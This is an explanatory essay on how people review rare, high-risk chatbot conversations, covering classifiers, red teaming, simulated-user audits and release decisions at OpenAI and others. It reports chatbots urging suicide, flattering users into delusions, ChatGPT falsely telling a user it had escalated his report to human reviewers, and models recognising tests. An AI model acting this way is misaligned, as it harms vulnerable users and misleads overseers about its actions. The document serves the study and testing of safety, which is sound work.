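# Human review of rare and high-risk conversations in consumer AI products

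## What is human review of an AI product, and which users and cases is it for?

Human review of an AI product means that people examine what the product does, or might do, and have some power to change it. The products discussed here are those the general public uses, which are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, companion apps in which a user talks to an artificial friend or partner, and the AI-written answers in search engines. In each, a language model, which is a program trained on very large amounts of writing to produce text, writes replies as the conversation happens, and no editor sees them before the user does. This hardly matters when the user wants a recipe or a spreadsheet formula, so the argument over human review concerns the small share of conversations in which a bad reply could contribute to a death, a psychotic episode or an assault.

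That remainder involves edge cases and vulnerable users. An edge case is a situation that rarely arises in a product's use and that its designers did not plan or test for well. A vulnerable user is someone who is more likely than most people to be harmed by a bad answer. Examples include children and people who are suicidal, psychotic or in danger from another person.

### The demand for review as a release condition

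Some critics want human review to be a condition of release that a firm's managers cannot overrule. In *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), the psychiatrist Allen Frances and his co-author, Ramos, call for rigorous stress testing before the public gets a chatbot, then continuous monitoring and public reporting of all adverse effects ("iatrogenic" means caused by medical treatment). Their model is drug approval in the United States, which requires laboratory research, randomized trials and expert review before a new drug can be sold, and continued monitoring afterwards.

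Frances and Ramos take their evidence from incidents described in news reports and journals. In one, a psychiatrist posed as a desperate 14-year-old boy and tried ten popular chatbots. Several urged him to kill himself, and one suggested that he kill his parents too. Frances and Ramos call their survey "necessarily anecdotal", and it doesn't show how often chatbots give such answers. But the psychiatrist needed only an invented story to get them, which suggests that the firms could have found them too.

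*How Can Chatbots Be Made Safe for Psychiatric Patients* (Frances, 2025) is a later interview with the software engineer Justin Angel, who thinks clinicians should lead the work and developers should adopt mandated reporting of safety incidents without waiting for a law. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media gave the product that rating after testing it and finding that it failed in five key areas. Such a rating rests on the same idea, that someone should test a product from the position of the user it is most likely to hurt, although it is not a rule about release.

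OpenAI would not dispute that idea. *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) lists safety evaluations before release and monitoring after it as standard steps. The disagreement is about how much of this work people should do, which cases they should review, and whether a bad result should be able to stop a launch.

Skeptics reply that reviewers can read only a small fraction of what a billion people write, and that much of it is intimate. They also fear delay. Frances and Ramos themselves say the existing, voluntary federal process for certifying chatbots is so slow that products are obsolete by the time they pass.

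### Four points at which a person can review

In pre-release review, people examine how a model or feature behaves before the public can use it. Reviewers write difficult prompts, play a user in crisis, or grade a model's answers to a fixed set of test conversations. Deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour is called red teaming. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work of this kind, in which psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses to serious mental health situations and compared a new model with older ones. Even these experts agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

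Reviewers can fix a fault at this stage before it harms anyone, but they find only what they look for. In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT began to encourage grand delusions and self-harm in some users. Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, argued in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that testing can catch such behaviour in advance, but that OpenAI had not run the right tests. Reviewers who test only short conversations will also miss faults that appear in long ones. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules.

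A person could also read each answer before it reaches the user. In theory this is the strongest protection, since it would stop a dangerous reply in the conversation where it arises, but it is impossible in a mass product. More than one billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If each of them received one answer a week and a reviewer spent one minute on it, the reviews would take a billion minutes, or about 16.7 million hours. That is full-time work for about 417,000 reviewers at 40 hours a week, and regular users get far more than one answer a week. The wait would also ruin the product for ordinary users and could harm someone in crisis.

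Software does this job instead. A classifier is an automated system that scores a message, image or conversation for a given kind of risk, and the threshold is the score above which it flags a case. ChatGPT automatically blocks replies that OpenAI's classifiers identify as breaking its safety rules. A firm could still hold a narrow class of answers for human approval, but a classifier would have to pick them out, and any harmful answer it missed would reach the user without that approval.

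Human review can also happen soon after a classifier flags a conversation, through escalation, which means the automated system passes the conversation to a person who can judge it and act. As of August 2025, OpenAI sent conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others to a small team that could ban accounts, and the company might refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons. For teenagers whose parents have linked accounts, OpenAI said that trained reviewers look at possible signs of serious self-harm and the company may then notify the parents.

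Escalation comes too late to change the answer that set off the flag, but it can interrupt a crisis that builds over days or weeks if someone gets to the case in time. This may not happen. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material, and Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered a report with that finding.

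Finally, people can later read an audit sample, a random selection of unflagged conversations, to find out what the classifier misses. This rarely helps the users in those conversations, who may have closed the app weeks before, but the firm can discover a kind of failure it did not know to look for, then write new tests or retrain the model. An audit sample might have helped OpenAI in early 2025. According to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company was not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. An early warning came from puzzling emails sent to the chief executive, Sam Altman, by people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. When a firm learns of a fault this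 late, often its only remaining remedy is retraction, which means withdrawing, rolling back or switching off a model or feature after the public has used it.

### Precision and recall

Escalation depends on a classifier, and recall and precision measure how good it is. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 conversations are dangerous. Prevalence, the share of all cases that are of the kind being looked for, is then 0.1%. Suppose also that the classifier flags 40 conversations, including 8 of the dangerous ones. Its recall, the share of true cases that it flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are true, is 8 out of 40, or 20%. The other 32 flagged conversations are false alarms, meaning that they were not dangerous.

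Lowering the classifier's threshold might catch a ninth dangerous conversation but also produce dozens more false alarms. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The two conversations the classifier missed are among 9,960 that nobody has a particular reason to open.

### Vulnerability as a passing state

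Users can become vulnerable and recover while using the same account, so a firm can't identify all of them at sign-up. Frances and Ramos lean towards treating vulnerable users as a fixed group when they call for screening instruments to filter out the people most at risk, including those with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, feelings of grandiosity, violent thoughts or social isolation. Some of these conditions last, but many are temporary, and a person can be well in March, sleepless and frightened in April, and well again by June.

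OpenAI gives the example of a user who enthusiastically says he can drive around the clock because he realized he was invincible after two nights without sleep. He has not called himself ill and does not feel ill. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT might not recognize the danger and might reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity. Age is also a limited guide to who is at risk. The Iowa Attorney General's website lists deaths in which reports have implicated AI output, including those of people aged 14, 16, 35 and 76.

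The firm has to infer vulnerability from what people type, which is hardest when they reveal little. In research shared with Fortune (2026), mpathic, a company founded by clinical psychologists, found that leading models were generally good at spotting clear crisis statements, such as a direct suicide threat, but less reliable with subtler signs. Even a user's age has to be guessed. OpenAI's October 2025 plans described a system that predicts whether a user is under 18 and defaults to the more protected version of ChatGPT when the prediction is uncertain. This default is sensible for age because adults can prove their age to leave the protected version, but it is hard to see how users could prove that they are not becoming manic.

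### How many people this concerns

The best public figures come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 the share of ChatGPT users who show certain signs in a given week. The company then had about 800 million weekly users, and the Australian Psychological Society converted the first two shares into numbers of people. The last column of the table applies the same shares to the billion weekly users of September 2026.

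| Sign in a given week | Share of users | People, at 800 million | People, at 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

The last column assumes that the shares have not changed. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, and the company does not seem to have published newer shares. The rows overlap because one person may show several signs, so they can't be added up to get a total. Each row gives the number of people in conversations where a bad answer would be dangerous, whether or not they received one. If ChatGPT responded well to 99% of the people in the first row, 12,000 people a week would still not get a good response, based on the 2025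 figure.

I would treat these shares as a guide only to the order of magnitude, hundreds of thousands to a few million people a week. OpenAI warns that they "may change materially" as its methods and its users' behaviour change, and that a small difference in measurement has a large effect when events are this rare. A detector that wrongly counted one healthy user in 2,000 would add 400,000 people to the second row, most of its total. The suicide figure for users may also be an undercount, because it covers only explicit indicators and misses people who hide their state. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, cautions more generally that AI companies are more inclined to publish what "reflect[s] positively upon the company". OpenAI released these shares in a post announcing that it had cut undesired responses by 65 to 80%.

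### Allan Brooks

One of these users was Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness. Over some 300 hours and more than a million words in 2025, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. He believed this for about three weeks, until another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him out of it. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) recounts the case. Adler read the whole conversation and published his analysis in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025).

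When Brooks realized what had happened, he wanted OpenAI to know so that it could protect other people. He told ChatGPT that someone needed to report this to the company. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation at once, and that it would be "logged, reviewed, and taken seriously". Brooks was sceptical and pressed it, and ChatGPT said that his distress had automatically triggered an internal flag and that it had also triggered one manually. When he asked for the status of his report a few hours later, ChatGPT said the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

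None of this was true. ChatGPT could not send a conversation to a human reviewer. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew this, but he found the replies so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added the ability since he left, which it had not.

Brooks then wrote directly to OpenAI's support team, described severe psychological harm and offered the full transcripts. After an automated screener, he received advice on how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He wrote back that this was "a serious report of psychological harm" and asked for escalation to the safety or legal team. The next reply was a generic message about chatbots making mistakes. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in the conversation. Adler told Nolan that the company had classifiers that could detect ChatGPT over-validating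 Brooks, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

Adler said people know that AI makes mistakes, but they hope that humans are watching and "catching the worst edge cases". An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved how it responds to people in distress. The improvements included directing them to professional help, strengthening safeguards and encouraging breaks in long sessions. These are all changes to the chatbot, and the spokesperson did not mention the support desk, where a person could have read what Brooks wrote.

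## How can people find rare failures before a product is released?

OpenAI heard from Allan Brooks only after ChatGPT had misled him for three weeks. Pre-release reviewers try to find such failures before customers do. This is difficult mainly because a failure can be too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size but still happen many times a day once the public is using the product.

### What a clean test proves

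Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 100,000, and testers run 10,000 conversations like those the public will have. Each has a 99.999% chance of avoiding the dangerous answer, so the chance that all of them avoid it is 0.99999 to the power of 10,000, or about 90%, and the testers will probably miss the problem. If the public then has 100 million conversations a day with the chatbot, about 1,000 of them will contain the dangerous answer.

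To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, testers need about 3/p conversations, where p is the failure rate. Here, that is 300,000. The chance of seeing no failure in n conversations is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small and falls to about 5% when pn reaches 3. By the same rule, a firm that sees no failures in 10,000 tests can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, that could still mean up to 30,000 failures a day.

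Graders also have to notice the failure. If they miss one in five failures, testers need 375,000 conversations instead of 300,000. Reviewing 300,000 conversations at five minutes each would take one person 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work.

Targeted tests reduce the number of conversations needed to find a rare failure. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or one in 2,000, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose that one conversation in 2,000 is with a suicidal user and the dangerous answer occurs only in those conversations. A failure rate of one in 100,000 overall is then one in 50 among suicidal users, and 150 tests of such conversations are about as likely to find the failure as 300,000 random ones. This works only if the testers have guessed correctly which users are at risk and how those users write. If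 the chatbot also fails people who have not slept for two nights, the 150 tests will not reveal it.

The score on a targeted test doesn't give the failure rate in ordinary use. OpenAI fills its tests with conversations likely to draw a bad answer. An updated GPT-5 model scored 91% on more than 1,000 such conversations about suicide and self-harm, but this doesn't mean that 9% of suicidal users got a bad answer. The score is more useful for comparing versions, and the previous GPT-5 model scored 77%.

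### Experts trying to provoke failures

Red teaming is targeted testing by hand. The tester chooses a kind of harm and a kind of user, writes messages as that user, reads each reply and changes approach when one doesn't work. Engineers can use the transcripts of failures for retraining and later tests.

A few skilled people can find many failures this way. For *DistressBench*, a project of the data company Scale AI, trained testers held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with one of Google's smaller Gemini models (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026). The model could pass conventional tests, in which a tester makes one harmful request and checks whether the model refuses, but it broke at least one safety rule in 18 of the 20 long conversations. Most often it flattered the user or went along with the user's beliefs, and it reinforced psychotic ideas in ten conversations.

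A result of 18 out of 20 shows how easily a determined expert can cause a failure, but ordinary users may encounter failures far less often. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues add that red teaming is laborious and hard to standardize, and that testers may settle into a few stock strategies that real users don't follow (*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, 2026).

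Clinicians can make the method more repeatable by designing the role plays in advance. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the company mpathic had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. It also tested how chatbots respond to signs of eating disorders, including those that users present as dieting, discipline or fitness. The chatbots did worse on eating disorders than on suicide, and a tester without clinical training might have too, since a question about cutting calories looks ordinary.

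### Clinicians' standards and grades

Someone has to decide which answers are acceptable. For its 2025 update, OpenAI drew on more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors. Each wrote ideal responses to mental health prompts, analysed and rated different models' answers, advised on the company's approach, or did some combination of these. OpenAI also keeps detailed guides to what good and bad answers look like and reviews its definitions with outside experts.

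The clinicians who graded responses found 39% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 model than from the older GPT-4o for severe mental health symptoms, 52% fewer for suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer for emotional reliance on the chatbot. But they agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time, which is a serious problem for setting a pass mark. If two clinicians agree on 75% of answers, they can't both approve more than 75% of the set. A firm that required 95% of answers to be approved by both could never release the model, while one that accepted approval from either could report up to 100% for the same answers.

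A pass mark needs a rule for handling disagreement between graders, and the firm should set that rule before the grades come in. Disagreement affects comparisons between versions less, because a strict grader is strict with both. But the firm also needs a pass mark, because a new model can be better than the old one and still not be good enough to release.

Clinicians agree much more often when the question is narrow. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Psychologists judged whether a conversation contained a risk of suicide or self-injury and, if so, whether the chatbot had provided crisis resources. Two of them agreed on 332 of 343 conversations, or 97%. In *DistressBench*, clinicians judged whether an answer met specific criteria, and their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect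 agreement. When they labelled conversations turn by turn, agreement fell to about 0.03, so a firm could not have used those labels to find where a conversation went wrong.

A firm could make release depend on narrow questions, such as whether an answer described a method of suicide or gave a way to reach a person. But an answer can pass all of these checks and still be poor. Rein and colleagues acknowledge this and say their scores are only weakly related to clinicians' overall judgment.

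Whether a model passes a safety test depends heavily on the pass mark. In one test, clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, they revised a model's draft of the criteria for a good answer, rewording most of it and adding many criteria of their own. The best of 25 models met 88.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%. A pass mark of 70% would therefore let at least half the models through. If a firm required models to meet every criterion in every conversation, none would pass, since the best model gave a perfect answer in 40.4% of conversations and the median model in 2.3%.

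The choice of measure also affects what the public hears. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in TIME in October, reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. *DistressBench*, from the same month, found that in 35.3% of the conversations in which a model fully recognized the crisis, it missed at least one step that clinicians had specified for getting the user to help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed step and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. So about 2% of all recognized crises ended with no route to help. Incomplete advice was more common than offering no route to help, and a firm would need different fixes for the two failures.

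Tests that look only for harmful text can also pass a model that gives an empty reply. One model in the study did this in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user was growing more agitated, but only 0.8% in those about planning a suicide.

### Simulated users in long conversations

In red teaming, a person has to type every message, which limits the number of conversations. In an audit from February 2026, Weilnhammer and colleagues used a language model to write the messages instead. They created 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, including confirmation of a belief, permission for a risky act and closeness to the chatbot.

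Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. It received a profile and instructions to stay in character while steering the conversation towards a safety failure, then exchanged up to ten rounds of messages with the chatbot being tested. A model also scored each of the chatbot's replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Each profile was run three times with each of nine chatbots, which produced 810 conversations.

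The scores rose as the conversations went on, most steeply when the simulated user was manic or psychotic. Part of the rise may come from the simulated user, which was trying to cause a failure and could keep changing its approach. But another experiment suggests that the chatbot's earlier replies also contribute. The researchers went back to the first reply that scored 7 or more, replaced it with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next replies were less concerning, and this effect persisted five turns later.

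Scores in the audit also differed widely between models, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowest and xAI's Grok 4 highest. Because Claude models had played the users and done the scoring, the researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5 in both roles. Its average score rose from 1.0 to 1.9, still below the second-lowest score in the original audit, 3.0. The researchers reached the models through the connection that software developers use, so the tests didn't include the filters and memory that a consumer product may add.

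Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested the public products themselves in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, a study from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government regulator, and the AI safety organization FAR.AI. In their test, MIRROR-Eval, a model plays six people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, each at two stages of a suicidal crisis. In the ideation stage the person thinks about suicide without a specific plan, and in the planning stage the person has a means, method or time in mind. The model held ten 20-turn conversations as each person at each stage with each of eight products or characters, for 960 conversations in all. Another model, GPT-5.4, gave a reply one red flag for each harmful behaviour it contained.

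| Product or character | Type | Conversations with five or more red flags |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | Companion app | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | Companion app | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | Companion app | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | General chatbot | 82.5% |
| Replika | Companion app | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General chatbot | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | General chatbot | 16.7% |
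| Claude Sonnet 5 | General chatbot | 10.0% |

A firm that tested only with vague sadness would have missed many of these failures, because the products behaved differently once the user had a plan. GPT-5.5 became safer, and its share of conversations with five or more red flags fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, while Grok's share rose from 65% to 100%. Replika's average rose from 6 red flags per conversation to 18, and the "Best Friend" character's rose from about 11 to 21. In 170 of the 240 planning-stage conversations with companion apps, the app glorified suicide, moved the user closer to acting or gave information about methods.

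A chatbot could also recognize a crisis and still respond harmfully. Grok recognized the risk in 85% of conversations, more than any companion app did, but its responses were about as harmful as theirs.

These tests are small, so they mostly find common failures. MIRROR-Eval had 120 conversations per product, and the February audit had 90 per chatbot. By the rule of three, no failures in 120 conversations would show, with 95% confidence, only that a product's failure rate with these simulated users was below 2.5%. Claude Sonnet 5, the safest product, received at least one red flag in 46.7% of its conversations, so requiring no red flags before release would have blocked all eight products.

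Twenty turns is also short compared with the 300 hours that Brooks spent with ChatGPT. Firms can test across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes giving ChatGPT short notes about earlier warning signs and testing whether it used them when a later request looked harmless on its own. Safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so outsiders can't tell how often the chatbot still fails.

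### AI graders in place of clinicians

Clinicians can't read every conversation that simulated users produce, so language models assign nearly all of these grades. On average, the models agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with one another. In the February audit, 27 clinicians supplied 488 ratings of single exchanges. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the AI grader's and 0.41 with one another's. Rein and colleagues used the majority verdict of three AI graders. Agreement between this panel and individual clinicians was 0.73 on the scale described above, compared with 0.64 between clinicians.

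The first comparison sets a low standard, since a correlation of 0.41 means that one clinician's rating explains about 17% of the variation in another's. The second somewhat favours the AI panel, as Rein and colleagues point out, because it compares a majority of three graders, which smooths out individual errors, with a single clinician. MIRROR-Eval has weaker support. Six experts reviewed its definitions of good and bad behaviour, but their review doesn't show how accurately GPT-5.4 applied them to 960 conversations.

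Average agreement is also the wrong measure for rare failures, because a grader can match clinicians on thousands of ordinary answers and miss the few that matter most. AI graders are good enough to sort large numbers of test conversations and compare versions of a model. Before a release, clinicians should also read a sample of the answers the AI graders passed, particularly in categories where a single failure could kill someone.

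### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

The clinicians in the February audit found its conversations realistic, rating them 4.15 out of 5 on average and calling only 1% of the exchanges clearly artificial. But *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes another clinician-designed test of chatbots, urges caution about such ratings because there is no agreed standard of realism. Clinicians may compare the simulated conversations with talk therapy, but people are usually more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist.

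Reviewers who read one conversation at a time may also miss patterns that appear only across many, according to *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026). One polite message looks natural, for example, but in *Lost in Simulation* (2026) simulated users were polite in 39.2% of their messages and real people in 19.9%. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that 29% of real people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from a GPT-4o simulator, and that simulators volunteered more specific information. It concludes that simulated users create an "easy mode" for the system under test. Both sets of figures come from studies of people who wanted an AI system to carry out a task, so they may not carry over to crises. If they do, the bias is dangerous, because a suicidal person who types four words gives a chatbot much less to recognize than a simulated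 one who explains everything.

Simulations of users with delusions also need to capture how they react when the chatbot disagrees with them. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed the user's position. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both situations, while another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude behaved much more like real users. A firm therefore has to check the particular simulator it uses.

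Real users also do things that a test writer would be unlikely to think of. Stamatis and colleagues describe a user of Ash who made up a code. Symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours showed how close the user was to acting, with red meaning "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's risk classifier did not flag the risk, but its conversational model interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources. Another user mentioned self-harm only as "SH", in the last message of a session, and was not offered crisis resources.

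Stamatis and colleagues argue that tests can also make a product look worse than it is. In one published test, Slingshot AI's product Ash gave harmful answers to 0.4% of the suicide and self-harm prompts, and to 10% when the tester added that the request was for a presentation. In 20,000 real conversations, the researchers found no suicidal user who failed to get crisis resources and three users at risk of self-injury who did, or 0.015%. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the comparison favors Ash because the tests left out the separate classifier that protects real users and most of the 20,000 conversations had nothing to do with self-harm. Among the 800 conversations that an AI grader had flagged as possibly involving suicide or self-injury, the three misses come to 0.38%. By the rule of three, finding no missed suicide risk in 20,000 conversations is still compatible with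 a true rate of up to about one miss in 6,700.

### Forecasts from old conversations and near misses

A firm that already has a product can test its next model on what real users wrote. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take past conversations from users who allow such use, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model writes the next reply. An AI grader then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release.

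Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to pick out tests, it flagged at least 98.9% of conventional ones, such as exam questions and coding tasks, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to that for real ones.

Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate OpenAI later measured. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations when the actual rate was 35.2. It was for a minor fault in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. For GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming rates would stay the same as the previous model's, but it was more accurate for the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed most.

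The method covers only the next reply, so it can't show a user and a chatbot drawing each other into a delusion over several weeks. It also leaves out conversations users had set to be temporary, which may well include some of the most sensitive ones. Like any other test, it is limited by its sample size, and Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

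In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk of failures that did not appear in testing. A chatbot's answers vary between attempts, so a prompt that draws a safe answer once may draw a harmful one on the thousandth try. The researchers measure the probability p that each prompt in a test set draws the harmful answer, then convert it into a score, −log(−log p). As the number of prompts grows, the highest scores rise in roughly a straight line with its logarithm. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to the number of prompts expected after release.

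Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces the harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the worst of 1,000 prompts produces it once in 100 attempts. If the line continues, the worst of 100,000 prompts will produce it about 13 times in 100. The testers may never have seen a harmful answer, but they can expect that some user's wording will routinely produce one.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. This is rough, but good enough for a firm to distinguish a remote danger from a likely one. They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions and on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but not on users in crisis. They also assumed that people would send the same kinds of prompts after release as before, so the forecast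 would not cover the user with the colour code if the test set contained nothing like that code.

### Release to a small share of users first

The remaining method is to give the new version to a small share of real users and monitor the results. If 1% of 100 million daily conversations go to the new version, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will happen about ten times a day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million will happen about once every ten days, and the firm would have to wait a month for a 95% chance that it had happened at least once. Jones and colleagues warn that a model can behave safely throughout a small trial and still reveal dangerous information when it handles billions of requests.

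A small release gives the firm conversations, ratings and complaints from real users, whose short messages, private codes and bad nights are missing from simulations. The firm still has to find the dangerous conversations, which could be, for example, ten in a million. Ratings may not help, because people can like an answer that is bad for them. Users in a small trial liked the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. A small release also exposes its users to any failures that remain, so it can't replace the earlier tests.

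A trial can also end too soon. A one-week trial that included Brooks would have ended before he had anything to complain about.

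## Who can stop a release when reviewers object?

A reviewer who finds a fault before release protects users only if someone then delays or changes the release. If managers can read the objection and launch anyway, the review is only advisory. OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o is an unusually clear example, because the company later said publicly that its testers had noticed something wrong and that it had released the update anyway.

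### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year. Engineers tested many small training changes separately, then combined them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of the April changes trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened the main training signal holding back sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the truth.

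Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times, describe how the company chose among many candidate versions. It kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests and tried them on some users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to different versions of a product. A version known internally as HH was the clear winner. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

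OpenAI also had experienced staff talk with each new model before launch, in what it called a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees told the Times that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI gives a milder account, saying that some testers found the model "slightly off" but were more concerned about tone and style, and that the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts may describe the same complaints, since gushing praise is also a matter of tone. The wording still matters because OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and managers can dismiss a report of an odd tone more easily than a report of a broken rule.

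OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so the testers had no score to support their objections. Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made that work part of the launch process. The OpenAI tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with users trying to cause harm, rather than users whom ChatGPT might flatter into a delusion.

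OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" when the update's results were good. It launched the update because users in the trial had liked the model.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users complained at once. When one of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI also found more serious effects, with the model validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage quickly. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

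The rollback of HH didn't remove the sycophancy entirely. It restored GG, a version from late March, and Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. If the Model Behavior team had been able to block HH, users would have stayed on GG, so a veto would have prevented only the sycophancy that HH added.

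OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised better training, more tests and more chances for users to try a model before launch. It didn't mention the testers' doubts. OpenAI disclosed those doubts in a second explanation on May 2, which called the decision to launch "the wrong call" and announced changes to the procedure. OpenAI said it would include sycophancy tests in every review and formally treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It planned an optional early testing phase for interested users and said it would announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

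### Tessa, a chatbot that changed after its review

OpenAI's testers had at least tried the version the public received, but the researchers who reviewed Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders, never approved the version that gave users dieting advice.

Psychologists at several American universities wrote Tessa's replies in advance, and the program chose among them. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how seven reviewers read its conversations every month for six months. The conversations contained 52,129 user comments and about 105,000 replies. The reviewers spent at most 60 hours in total reading them, or little more than a second per message, and also held eight one-hour meetings.

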